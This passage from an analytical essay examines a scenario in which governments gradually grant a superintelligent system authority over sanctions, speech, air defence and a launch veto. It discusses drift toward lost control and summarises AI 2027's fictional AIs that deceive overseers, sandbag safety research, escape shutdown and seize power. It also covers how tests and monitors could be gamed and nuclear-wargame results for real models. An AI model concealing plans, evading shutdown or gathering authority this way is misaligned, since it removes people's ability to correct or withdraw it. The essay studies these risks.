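The human mediators in these studies weren't seasoned diplomats, and none of the participants commanded an army. The models were also far weaker than those of late 2026. The method carries over best to the scenario. A machine predicts what each person will accept and uses those predictions to find wording that many people can accept. The same predictions would help a mediator steer a group towards a conclusion the mediator had chosen. At step 2 the parties can still reject the draft, but a government that rejects a proposal widely seen as fair will have to justify its decision, especially to the countries that send it aid.

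At step 4, the argument for giving the system authority is that it can act faster than governments. Suppose the system finds out which trader is paying for a militia's ammunition and advises forty governments to freeze the account. The governments don't meet for three weeks, but the trader can empty the account in about three minutes. The sensible remedy is to let the system freeze the account first and have the governments review the decision later. But the account is already frozen when the review starts, so whoever wants the money released has to make the case for releasing it.

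The same thing happens to speech at step 5. If a false rumour starts with 100 people and doubles its audience every ten minutes, more than 400,000 people will have heard it after two hours. A platform that waits for a human committee will usually act too late, and, as with the militia, each delay leads to deaths that can be counted. So the platform follows the system's rulings at once and hears appeals afterwards, when the post's audience has moved on.

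### Watching and cutting off

How much power these grants give depends on the structure of the networks. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to grow a few hubs that carry most of the traffic. Newcomers join the service that everyone else uses because it is worth more to them, and one hub is cheaper than many separate links. Connecting 11,000 banks directly to one another would take about 60 million lines, while connecting each of them to a single hub would take 11,000.

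Whoever has authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut somebody off from it. Farrell and Newman call the first the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everybody else, and the second the *chokepoint effect*. Businesses usually build hubs to save money, and governments discover these other uses later.

Their main example is SWIFT, the message service that banks use to instruct each other to make payments. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared having to depend on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 it linked about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried 6.5 billion messages a year. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked for access to its records, and SWIFT refused, saying it was only a carrier, like a telephone company.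 After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which made the demand hard to resist, and for years it secretly helped the Treasury trace terrorist money.

In 2012, under American pressure and worried itself about Iran's nuclear programme, the European Union forbade SWIFT to serve the Iranian banks it had sanctioned. This cut off Iran's central bank and other major institutions from the international payment system. Restoring their access became one of Iran's main demands in the negotiations that led to the nuclear agreement of 2015. By Farrell and Newman's account, the chokepoint helped to bring about a negotiated settlement, which is what the coalition hopes to get from step 4. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and threatened SWIFT with sanctions, and SWIFT removed key Iranian banks despite the European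 Union's objections.

Farrell and Newman write about states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition more broadly, as one in which "an actor" exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. This definition also covers private actors, such as Elon Musk and his company SpaceX in the war in Ukraine. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones depended on SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, which did not cover the area. The Ukrainians asked for coverage and Musk refused, saying a year later that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in "a major act of war". Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) first reported that Musk had switched the service off, but Isaacson later corrected this to say that Musk had declined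 to switch it on.

According to Isaacson, Musk was afraid that the attack would provoke a nuclear response. So the owner of a communications hub limited a military operation to prevent a larger war, which is more or less what the coalition would want its system to do. A Ukrainian presidential adviser replied that the ships went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. It is uncertain which judgement was better. Musk was able to make the decision because Ukraine had no comparable service to turn to.

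### AI in the banks

In the hub cases people give the orders, but in banks software increasingly does the monitoring and some of the blocking. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, gives an example in its June 2026 draft guidelines, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A large international bank was already using AI to monitor more than 80 million signals a day, from card payments to customers' behaviour on its app. It then built an AI agent that looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to block them. Human analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20 percent compared with a year earlier.

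In trading, large firms have long used machine learning for high-frequency trading and forecasting how much prices will move. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that firms let generative AI trade entirely on its own, but some are trying out agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders.

To comply with sanctions, banks compare the names of customers and payees with official lists. The usual software looks for similar spellings and raises many false alarms. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025), Allen and Hatfield, of the US Federal Reserve Board, tested language models on this task. The models produced 92 percent fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and detected 11 percent more of the true matches. They were also more than ten thousand times slower, so Allen and Hatfield suggest using them only for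 hard cases. This kind of screening applies a list that governments have drawn up, whereas in step 4 the system itself decides who belongs on the list.

The Financial Stability Board warns that an AI agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. As banks use more agents, people can't realistically watch their decisions as they happen, and some actions may be difficult or impossible to reverse. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the board's final guidelines, published in October, ask firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The board also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now says firms should recognise that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", which is the same claim as premise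 1.

These guidelines are not binding. When it published the draft, the Financial Stability Board (2026) stated that it was not setting an international standard and had not written the practices to address the latest risks from the most advanced models. The guidelines do leave humans the final say over important decisions, as the bank with the fraud agent does. In the peace scenario, the system would propose sanctions and governments would have to approve them. This is a real safeguard as long as the officials who approve a sanction can judge it independently. A bank can check its fraud decisions because customers complain when it blocks an honest payment. Officials would have no similar check on a forecast that a payment will lead to a war in two years. If they blocked the payment and no war followed, they could not tell whether the sanction had prevented it or the forecast had been wrong.

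### Nine minutes of conversation

A system that advises mediators and rules on incitement also talks to people, and experiments from 2025 give an idea of how far conversation can change their opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

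| Model | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 8.6 points |

A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained, so a shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four. These are points on a scale of agreement, not shares of the vote. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved from 45 to 55, or that one person in ten changed sides completely.

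The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect by 27 percent compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, about one every 20 seconds in a conversation of average length. Few people could check claims at that rate, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

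In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found larger effects than video advertisements usually have. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* reports a shift of around ten points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. The commentators Vargiu and Nai observed that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides even when instructed to be truthful, because they have more information on some subjects than others (Nature Asia, 2025).

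All these participants had agreed to talk to an AI, and in the study by Lin and colleagues they knew that it would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, most people won't spend nine minutes talking to an AI about air defence, and they also hear opposing arguments. Persuasive AI isn't scarce, either. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial one. If the system moves people ten points in favour of step 8 and an opposition party uses its own model to move them ten points back, the two effects roughly cancel out.

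Competing persuaders no longer offset each other if one of them also controls which messages get through. A small advantage in persuasion matters little in an open argument, but the power to decide what counts as incitement could make even an average persuader the only one people hear. Under step 5, the system has that power while also arguing its own case.

### A filter for incitement, a filter for dissent

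How easily the system could remove criticism of itself depends on what counts as incitement. The coalition probably meant posts that call for killing, which would not include a speech about taking back command of the national air defences. But a system that minimises deaths has a reason to define incitement by a post's effect rather than its content, because a calm, false report that the neighbours are massing troops may lead to more deaths than a page of furious insults. If incitement means any post that makes violence more likely, it may include a reasoned speech in favour of leaving the coalition, and the system could remove that speech without aiming to protect itself.

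Sanctions have the same double use. In step 4, the system penalises people who pay for fighting. A government that wants to command its own forces again has to pay for crews, radars and communication links, and these purchases look like preparations for war. A system that can see the payments would detect the plan before the government announced it, and could use the chokepoint that stopped the trader's ammunition to make it very hard for the ministry of defence to pay for the radars.

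The coalition could write exceptions into the rules, such as protecting all speech about the system and exempting members' defence budgets from sanctions. But a warlord could then protect every call for murder by adding a complaint about the system, and a government could avoid sanctions by putting the cost of a planned invasion in its defence budget. To decide how much violence to tolerate for the sake of open debate, the coalition would have to set *w*, the number of deaths that a point of freedom is worth, and it never did. A system with *w* at zero would advise against every exception, and its casualty estimates might be right.

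### Too many banks, too many newspapers

One objection is that nobody could control all these systems, because the world has thousands of banks, well over a hundred currencies and countless websites, and people also pay in cash and talk in person. Political scientists in the liberal tradition have made a more careful version of this argument. According to Farrell and Newman, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected networks to have several competing hubs and to become less lopsided over time, and Anne-Marie Slaughter described a web in which many paths connect any two points. If they are right, a government that loses one path can use another.

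The objection is right about controlling all the websites and banks, but the system needs only the hubs they share, and they share more of those than it might seem. Farrell and Newman cite a 2013 figure that about 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of the internet traffic between continents. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them near the Egyptian coast, and large parts of the Middle East and South Asia lost their internet connection. AI is adding more hubs, because competing banks increasingly rent their models and computing power from the same few suppliers. The Financial Stability Board warns that this may lead the banks to all react to a crisis in the same way. In a letter to the G20 in August 2026, its chair, Andrew Bailey, called on financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for disruption across many firms or "shared technology dependencies" at once, as Martin (2026)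 reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. Bailey was worried about cyberattacks, but relying on the same suppliers also makes many banks vulnerable to a system that controls those suppliers.

A stronger version of the objection is that a hub is useful only to those with the authority to give it orders, and governments often share that authority or lack it. Cutting Iran off from SWIFT in 2012 took both American and European pressure. The United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic but mostly didn't try to cut countries off, because of its own laws and its commitment to an open internet. Divided authority does offer protection, but the eight steps remove it by consent, since forty governments pool their rights over the hubs and hand them to one system. How much control the system gains depends on which governments take part. If they include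 the United States and the large European countries, they bring SWIFT and most of the big technology companies with them, while forty small countries would bring very little.

Using a chokepoint can also weaken it, by prompting others to seek alternatives. Russia began to build its own payment-message system in 2014, after American threats to cut it off from SWIFT. European politicians started to discuss an independent channel when the United States reimposed its sanctions on Iran in 2018. A superintelligence that planned decades ahead would therefore rarely cut people off and would watch them far more often, because people seldom build a new network to escape surveillance they haven't noticed. Members might then see the chokepoints used only against warlords and take this as proof that the power was safe.

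Even a complete cut-off doesn't force a determined government to give in. Iran lost access to SWIFT more than three years before it agreed to the nuclear deal, and the war in Ukraine continued after major Russian banks lost access in 2022. A single member set on leaving could probably withstand the losses if it could still feed its people and pay its soldiers in its own currency. Forty foreign ministers could also meet in a room without telephones and agree to shut down the system. But most of them would then have to explain to a parliament, and to voters who have lived for years without a war, why they wanted to shut down the system that had kept the peace, and they would have to do so over networks that the system governs.

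## How approved steps add up to lost control

Those foreign ministers would be trying to undo eight decisions that they or their predecessors had approved. Premise 3 is that people approve each step on its own merits, and premise 4 is that they can't undo the steps' combined result. It isn't obvious how both could be true, because anyone who votes on step 8 knows about the first seven.

### The arithmetic of eight steps

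Suppose each step cuts war deaths by 20% and reversibility by 15%, relative to their levels just before the step. Reversibility here means the chance that the coalition, if it decided to take back everything it had granted, would succeed within a year. These figures are made up, and real steps would not be so uniform.

| After step | War deaths (% of start) | Reversibility (% of start) |
|---|---|---|
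| 1. Forecasts | 80 | 85 |
| 2. Advice to mediators | 64 | 72 |
| 3. Ceasefire monitoring | 51 | 61 |
| 4. Aid and sanctions | 41 | 52 |
| 5. Limits on incitement | 33 | 44 |
| 6. Air defence | 26 | 38 |
| 7. Launch veto | 21 | 32 |
| 8. No single off switch | 17 | 27 |

A rule that lets each step remove up to 15% of the remaining reversibility allows all eight steps. A rule that requires reversibility to stay at or above 70% of its starting level allows the first two and blocks the third. The rules use the same figures and differ only in the baseline. Anyone who designs a penalty for an AI system's impact on the world must also choose a baseline. A stricter limit per step wouldn't help much, because whoever proposes the steps can make them smaller. With a limit of 5%, 25 steps would bring reversibility down to 28%.

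The trade-off also gets worse with each step, even though the percentages stay the same. Each step cuts the remaining deaths by 20% and the remaining reversibility by 15%, so a committee that approved step 1 seems to have no reason to refuse step 8. But measured in points of the starting level, step 1 cuts deaths by 20 points and reversibility by 15, while step 8 cuts deaths by 4.2 and reversibility by 4.8. Someone who values a point of each equally should stop after step 5, just before the system takes over air defence.

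The floor also means more deaths. If the starting level is the roughly 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, stopping after two steps leaves about 157,000 deaths a year, and completing all the steps leaves about 41,000. Anyone who defends the floor has to justify some 115,000 additional deaths a year to keep an option that the coalition may never use. The floor is also crude, since it blocks whatever step happens to come third, which here is ceasefire monitoring, one of the easier grants to take back. If the first three steps each brought a loss of only 2% and the rest 15%, the same floor would block step 5 instead.

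Reviewers also have to estimate these losses, and small errors add up. If they think each step reduces reversibility by 10% when it actually reduces it by 15%, they will put reversibility at 73% after the third step and approve that step, although the true figure is 61%.

### How a series of improvements can end badly

If a single decision-maker has consistent preferences, sees everything that each step does, and judges every step to be an improvement, they must also judge the world after step 8 to be better than the world at the start. Several well-known puzzles show what can happen when one of these conditions fails.

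In "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway. In good weather, travellers sensibly chose to drive, fly or take the bus. But the railway was also the service they could rely on in bad weather, and it closed for lack of passengers without anyone asking them whether they wanted to keep it. If a hundred consumers each choose *x*, they may together bring about a result that they would have voted against. Kahn wrote that the consumer "can be victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which he chooses (quoted in Futility Closet, *A Closed Road*, 2016). Something similar could happen at step 1. A foreign ministry that uses the system's forecasts can save money by not replacing an analyst who retires. If forty ministries do this for ten years, nobody is left to check the forecasts, though no government voted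 for that result.

Kahn's travellers each chose separately, but the coalition votes as a body and could look at the total, so its case needs a different explanation. The philosopher Warren Quinn offered one in "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990). A person wears a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week the person may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but may never move down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so moving up always seems worthwhile. At the top the person has $10 million and is in such pain that they would gladly give it all back to return to 0. The person can see every consequence, but prefers each step to the one before and the start to the end. Quinn's remedy was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even when one more step looks attractive. The 70% floor is such a stopping point, and its defenders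 have to expect the third step to look attractive.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the strategist Thomas Schelling considered a case where somebody else chooses the size of the steps. He joked that a child must have invented *salami tactics*, which means taking slice by slice what one couldn't get all at once. A child forbidden to swim sits on the bank with its feet in the water. When nobody objects, it stands up, then wades about, and soon its parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight. They would have enforced the rule if the child had plunged in, but no single movement seems worth a quarrel. This would apply to the eight steps only if somebody, perhaps the system or a government that favours it, were deliberately dividing a larger change into small ones.

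### When the votes change and the voters don't

The sceptic's argument also assumes a single decision-maker, but the coalition has forty. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that *others* will later make a decision you oppose. The risk depends on whether those others will draw a line between the two decisions, regardless of whether anyone could draw a sensible one.

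One of Volokh's examples is a vote on banning marijuana, in which some people dislike the ban but dislike an unenforced ban even more. The example also works, with the same proportions, for a coalition deciding whether to monitor a ceasefire and whether to punish those who break it. Suppose any change needs 22 of the coalition's 40 votes.

| Governments | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
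|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Neither | Monitoring only | Monitoring and penalties |
| 8 | Neither | Monitoring and penalties | Monitoring only |
| 8 | Monitoring only | Neither | Monitoring and penalties |
| 4 | Monitoring only | Monitoring and penalties | Neither |
| 4 | Monitoring and penalties | Neither | Monitoring only |
| 12 | Monitoring and penalties | Monitoring only | Neither |

A proposal to introduce monitoring and penalties together gets 20 votes and fails. Monitoring alone gets 24 and passes. A proposal to add penalties then also gets 24, because the eight governments in the second row think the worst outcome is a visible breach that goes unpunished. Later, a proposal to abolish both gets 20 votes and fails, and one to abolish only the penalties gets 16. No government has changed its preferences, but a different eight, which wanted monitoring without penalties, have helped bring about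 the result they like least and can't reverse it by voting.

If every member had to agree to each step, 16 governments could stop the penalties. But if reversing earlier steps also required everyone's agreement, a single satisfied member could keep the whole arrangement in place.

Earlier spending can have the same effect. In another of Volokh's examples, only 42% of voters would support installing street cameras with face recognition from scratch, partly because of the cost, but 56% would support plain cameras. Once those are up, 60% support adding the software, since it costs nothing extra. Similarly, the satellites and sensors that the coalition buys for step 3 would make the early warning network in step 6 cheaper.

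Volokh also describes how people tend to credit a new policy for a good thing that follows it, and want more of the policy, even when the cause was something else. The risk is greater when the benefits are quick and easy to count while the drawbacks are spread out, and when the policy's backers do the evaluation. All of this fits the coalition fairly well. For example, researchers publish war deaths every year, but no institute publishes an annual figure for reversibility.

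Some of the other mechanisms fit less well. Volokh notes that voters pay little attention to small changes, and that journalists are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step in a sequence. This might help a system get from forecasts to sanctions, but people would almost certainly notice if it were given a veto over nuclear weapons.

In Volokh's account, a first step doesn't always lead to the next. Policy can stop at a middle position if voters at each extreme prefer it to the opposite extreme, because moderates can then vote with one side to reach the middle and with the other to stay there. A firm limit can also make a first step easier to accept. For example, governments that fear the launch veto may accept ceasefire monitoring more readily if a treaty that is hard to amend rules out the veto.

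### What changes between the votes

So far, only the measures in force have changed between votes. But eight steps would take years, and much else would change in that time. Most of those changes would make the steps harder to reverse.

Skills disappear when people stop practising them, and also when people stop learning them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in abilities that they expect machines to take over. An eighteen-year-old who thinks that software will run air defence by 2045 will choose another career now, so some of the skill can be lost before the coalition votes to hand air defence over. Suppose that this alone reduces reversibility by 3% a year and that the coalition takes a step every two years. After sixteen years, reversibility would be 17% instead of 27%.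 A coalition that obeyed the 70% floor and stopped after step 2, at 72%, would still fall below the floor in the second year without voting for anything more. Checking the floor only when somebody proposes a new step would miss this decline.

Alternatives to the system also disappear, much as Kahn's railway did. A company that sells satellite pictures of ceasefire lines will leave the business once its main customers rely on the system instead. If a government wants to buy such pictures ten years later, nobody will be selling them.

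Withdrawal also becomes more dangerous because the system works. Taking back all eight grants would raise war deaths from 17% of the starting level to 100%, roughly a sixfold increase. The increase could be larger if the old ways of keeping peace no longer work, which may be the case if two countries have left a border dispute unsettled for sixteen years because the system stopped them from fighting over it. Even getting back above the floor would require the coalition to undo six of the eight steps, which would nearly quadruple deaths. A candidate who proposed this would probably lose the election, despite being right that the coalition had gone too far.

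This last change also affects the choices governments have when they vote. The forty governments compared step 1 with the world as it was. By step 8, their realistic options are to keep the present arrangement, extend it slightly, or return to war. A government can have good reason to extend it and still regret having reached the point where it faces that decision.

### Drift without a plan

The scenario so far leaves open what the system is trying to do beyond reducing conflict. In *drift*, the system has no plan, and each step is just the best next one. With a *concealed plan*, the system aims for the final position from early on and chooses its advice to get there. There are published accounts of both.

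Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control through gradual drift. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems depend on people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them fairly content, and its soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less.

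If AI systems did most of the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. Firms and governments that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that didn't, and the winners would use their influence to remove obstacles to more automation. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, even while each one "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that repairs can move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, it protects those people's incomes but makes them dependent on the state, at a time when the state depends less on them. Step 8 is a repair of this type, since it solves members' distrust of each other by making all of them more dependent on the system.

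But much of their argument applies only weakly to the eight steps. Competition drives their account, while the forty governments are cooperating, and a member that keeps its own analysts won't go bankrupt. The eight steps also leave most people in their jobs, so governments still need them as workers and taxpayers. The argument applies best to the armed forces, where the later steps make governments less dependent on people who could refuse an order. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. The peace scenario needs less progress, since its system is a superintelligence from the beginning, but it needs the system to keep succeeding. A serious failure at step 3 would give the members a reason to stop and review the steps they had already approved.

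Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people lose by keeping a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it. By the earlier arithmetic, keeping the 70% floor means about 115,000 more deaths a year, so somebody would probably propose an exception every time a war broke out.

### A plan that looks like good service

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which an AI conceals its plan. The story has two endings, and the relevant one is where the companies keep racing. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses a system called Agent-4 to do most of its research. The company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep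 using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 knows which evidence would make the committee stop and which would make it more trusting, and it makes sure the committee sees only the second kind. It gives excellent advice, and senior officials come to use it for hours every day. It gains autonomy as it proves its worth to the administration. It could perhaps seize power at once, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it prefers to work through existing institutions. AI 2027 adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had no superhuman power of persuasion and were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

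In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese systems argue in Beijing that America is doing the same. Both countries arm rapidly. In 2029 they reach a settlement to end the build-up and use AI peacefully. At the AIs' suggestion, both countries replace their systems with a new one, Consensus-1. The two AIs design it together, and its supposed goal is to help both countries, and everyone else, flourish. International monitors watch as America replaces Agent-5 on all of its chips.

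The treaty is a sham, though neither country means to cheat the other. The two misaligned AIs have made a real bargain with each other to avoid a war between them. Their distorted goals carry over into Consensus-1, and no other system is left to oppose it. For a while, people enjoy unprecedented stability, cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and they trust Consensus-1 more with every week that passes without treachery. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone because they are in the way.

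The 2029 settlement is the closest parallel to the coalition's project in either account. Two hostile powers hand their security to a shared AI system, which does keep the peace between them. The monitors can confirm that the new system has replaced the old ones but have no way to verify its goals.

The rest of the story in *AI 2027* differs from the eight steps in ways that make control easier to lose. Everything happens within about three years, the committee is racing a competitor, and an AI that is already hostile designs the next one. The coalition might have decades and no close competitor. *AI 2027* presents its story as one of many possible futures and says its forecasts become considerably more uncertain after 2026.

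A sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes one of these conditions by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors. The government has one of their models test Agent-4. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the President has Agent-4 shut down anyway because it is "more likely than not to be misaligned". By then Agent-4 has already escaped, and it offers its services to other governments. It reasons that the United States and China had less to lose by giving it up, since each has another advanced model, while most countries have none. The coalition is like most countries in this respect, because it has put a single system in charge of everything and has nothing to fall back on.

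### Telling drift from a plan

The two cases look much alike to the members. In both, the system gives good advice, fewer people die and the governments grant it more authority. A preference for authority doesn't prove that the system has a concealed plan, because a system with no hidden purpose may sincerely recommend step 7 as the best way to save lives. With a concealed plan, the reasons the system gives are not the ones that determine its advice.

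The coalition could ask the system how hard each step would be to reverse. A system that is drifting into control without planning to might never have mentioned this, because nobody had told it that reversibility mattered, but it should answer honestly when asked, even if its answer leads members to reject the step. A system that plans to take control has a reason to understate the difficulty. The members could check the answer by running their air defences without the system for a week.

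They could also offer it choices in which the option that best reduces conflict gives the system less authority. Suppose one measure would cut deaths by 20% under a human agency, and another would cut them by 18% under the system's command. A system that only picks the best next step should recommend the human agency. If it recommends itself, it should be able to explain openly why that will save more lives later.

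The coalition could also test the system's forecasts for bias. Suppose that it refuses the system extra authority on 20 occasions, and that each time the system has forecast how many people will die as a result. Honest forecasts should be too high about as often as they are too low, so the chance of 16 or more of the 20 being too high by luck is about 0.6%. But the coalition can check such a forecast only when it refuses, and in the scenario it never refuses. Even a bias wouldn't prove that the system has a plan, because developers could have caused it by accident if they rewarded the system for having its advice followed.

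More direct evidence would have to come from inside the system. The fictional scenario *AI 2027* gives a believable picture of how such evidence might look. Researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to. Each finding has an innocent explanation (probes, for example, raise false alarms), and the committee accepts these explanations.

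A superintelligence with a plan would probably recognise many of these tests and pass them. Passing them all would therefore be much weaker evidence than failing one, which would strongly suggest a plan. To keep control, though, the members may not need to know whether the system has a plan or control is drifting away without one. Refusing any step that would take reversibility below a set minimum stops both at the same point, provided that people who don't depend on the system measure the reversibility.

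### Does proven reliability protect the coalition?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that institutions would ever get so far with a dangerous system. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it takes this literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it before anyone gives it control of a steel mill, let alone the world's resources.

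The history of many industries supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, largely because developers couldn't safely put them on the road faster. The companies with the worst safety records mostly failed, while Waymo, which was cautious, came out ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to be no better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and they think "superintelligence", as people usually conceive it, is incoherent. If they are right about forecasting, step 1 would bring little benefit, and the scenario would be unlikely to get much further.

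Their objection is strong when the failure is crude. A system that aimed only to reduce deaths might advise a mediator at step 2 to have the opposition's newspapers shut down. The mediator would be appalled, and the governments would hear about it while the system was still only an adviser.

Relying on past tests to grant more authority works less well when a system can hide how it would behave later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system would abuse a launch veto. If an abusive system had a 30% chance of failing each of five independent tests, and a safe one always passed, then passing all five would lower that chance to about 1.8%. But if an abusive system always passes when it has little to gain by failing, the chance stays at 10% however many low-stakes tests it passes. Passing a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous system would have been more likely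 to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can look for it by examining a system's internals and using other AI systems. This is a fair answer if the tools are good enough at the time, but nobody can promise that they will be for a system far more capable than its examiners.

A system can also fail when the stakes are high without deceiving anybody, as one of their examples shows. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, among other facts, so in the tests it was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Forecasts of war could go wrong in the same way if the system learned from troop movements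 that governments had ordered because they already expected to fight.

Hospitals see enough patients to discover such an error, but nuclear crises are rare. To be 95% confident that the system mishandles fewer than one crisis in a hundred, the coalition would have to watch it handle about 300 in a row without a mistake. At one crisis a year, that would take three centuries, so the members would have to rely on simulations and on the system's record in other work, such as mediation and sanctions.

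Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and the Pentagon's demand that its forces adopt new models within 30 days suggests that armed forces may not adopt AI as slowly as hospitals and car makers. They also acknowledge that safety pressure has worked badly on social media, where it is hard to trace a harm back to a product. The harm from step 5 would be at least as hard to trace, because people won't know if the system has removed a speech that would have changed their country's politics.

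The objection is weakest against drift, because in that case the system really is reliable. The governments let it advise mediators because it forecasts well, then let it monitor ceasefires because it advises well. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the path to adoption as "demonstrating appropriate behavior in increasingly consequential situations", which is also a fair description of the eight steps. A government can infer from a good record that the system will probably do the next job well, but not whether the government could take the job back. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that designers make a system's actions reversible, so a coalition that followed all of their advice would be much safer than one that asked only for a good record. To follow it all, the coalition would need to test its ability to withdraw as regularly as it tested the system, and to accept some extra deaths during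 the tests.

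## What present AI systems do in comparable situations

Before the first vote, the forty governments could look at how existing models behave when they handle a crisis, object to an order or run into an obstacle. Researchers have put models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers, looked for situations in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) defy their users, and counted how often agents cheat at ordinary work. The results are mainly relevant to premises 1 and 2, which are about the system, and much less to the other three, which are about governments and what people want.

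### Playing the leader of a nuclear power

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, the model on each side assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to represent accidents.

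| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with threats of strategic strikes, or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so 86% means 12 out of 14. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident pushed it beyond the action it had chosen. Gemini chose all-out war once.

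Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model ever used one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which they did in about 7% of moves. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

These figures are alarming, but they don't show that a system asked to make peace would start a nuclear war. The models played rival leaders, and nobody asked them to reduce conflict. Payne's instructions made one of the leaders inclined to take risks, and in some scenarios backing down would have had serious consequences, such as the loss of other allies. A model that refused to back down under those conditions may partly have been playing its role well.

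The games give premise 1 some support, because the models pursued victory and gave little weight to the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which most people would take for granted. But a system that cared too much about peace would be more likely to block a justified launch than to order a reckless one. The games provide no evidence about premise 2, because a player could gain territory but not authority over its own government. If anything, they weaken premise 3, because a parliament that had read about them would be less willing to give a similar model access to its arsenal.

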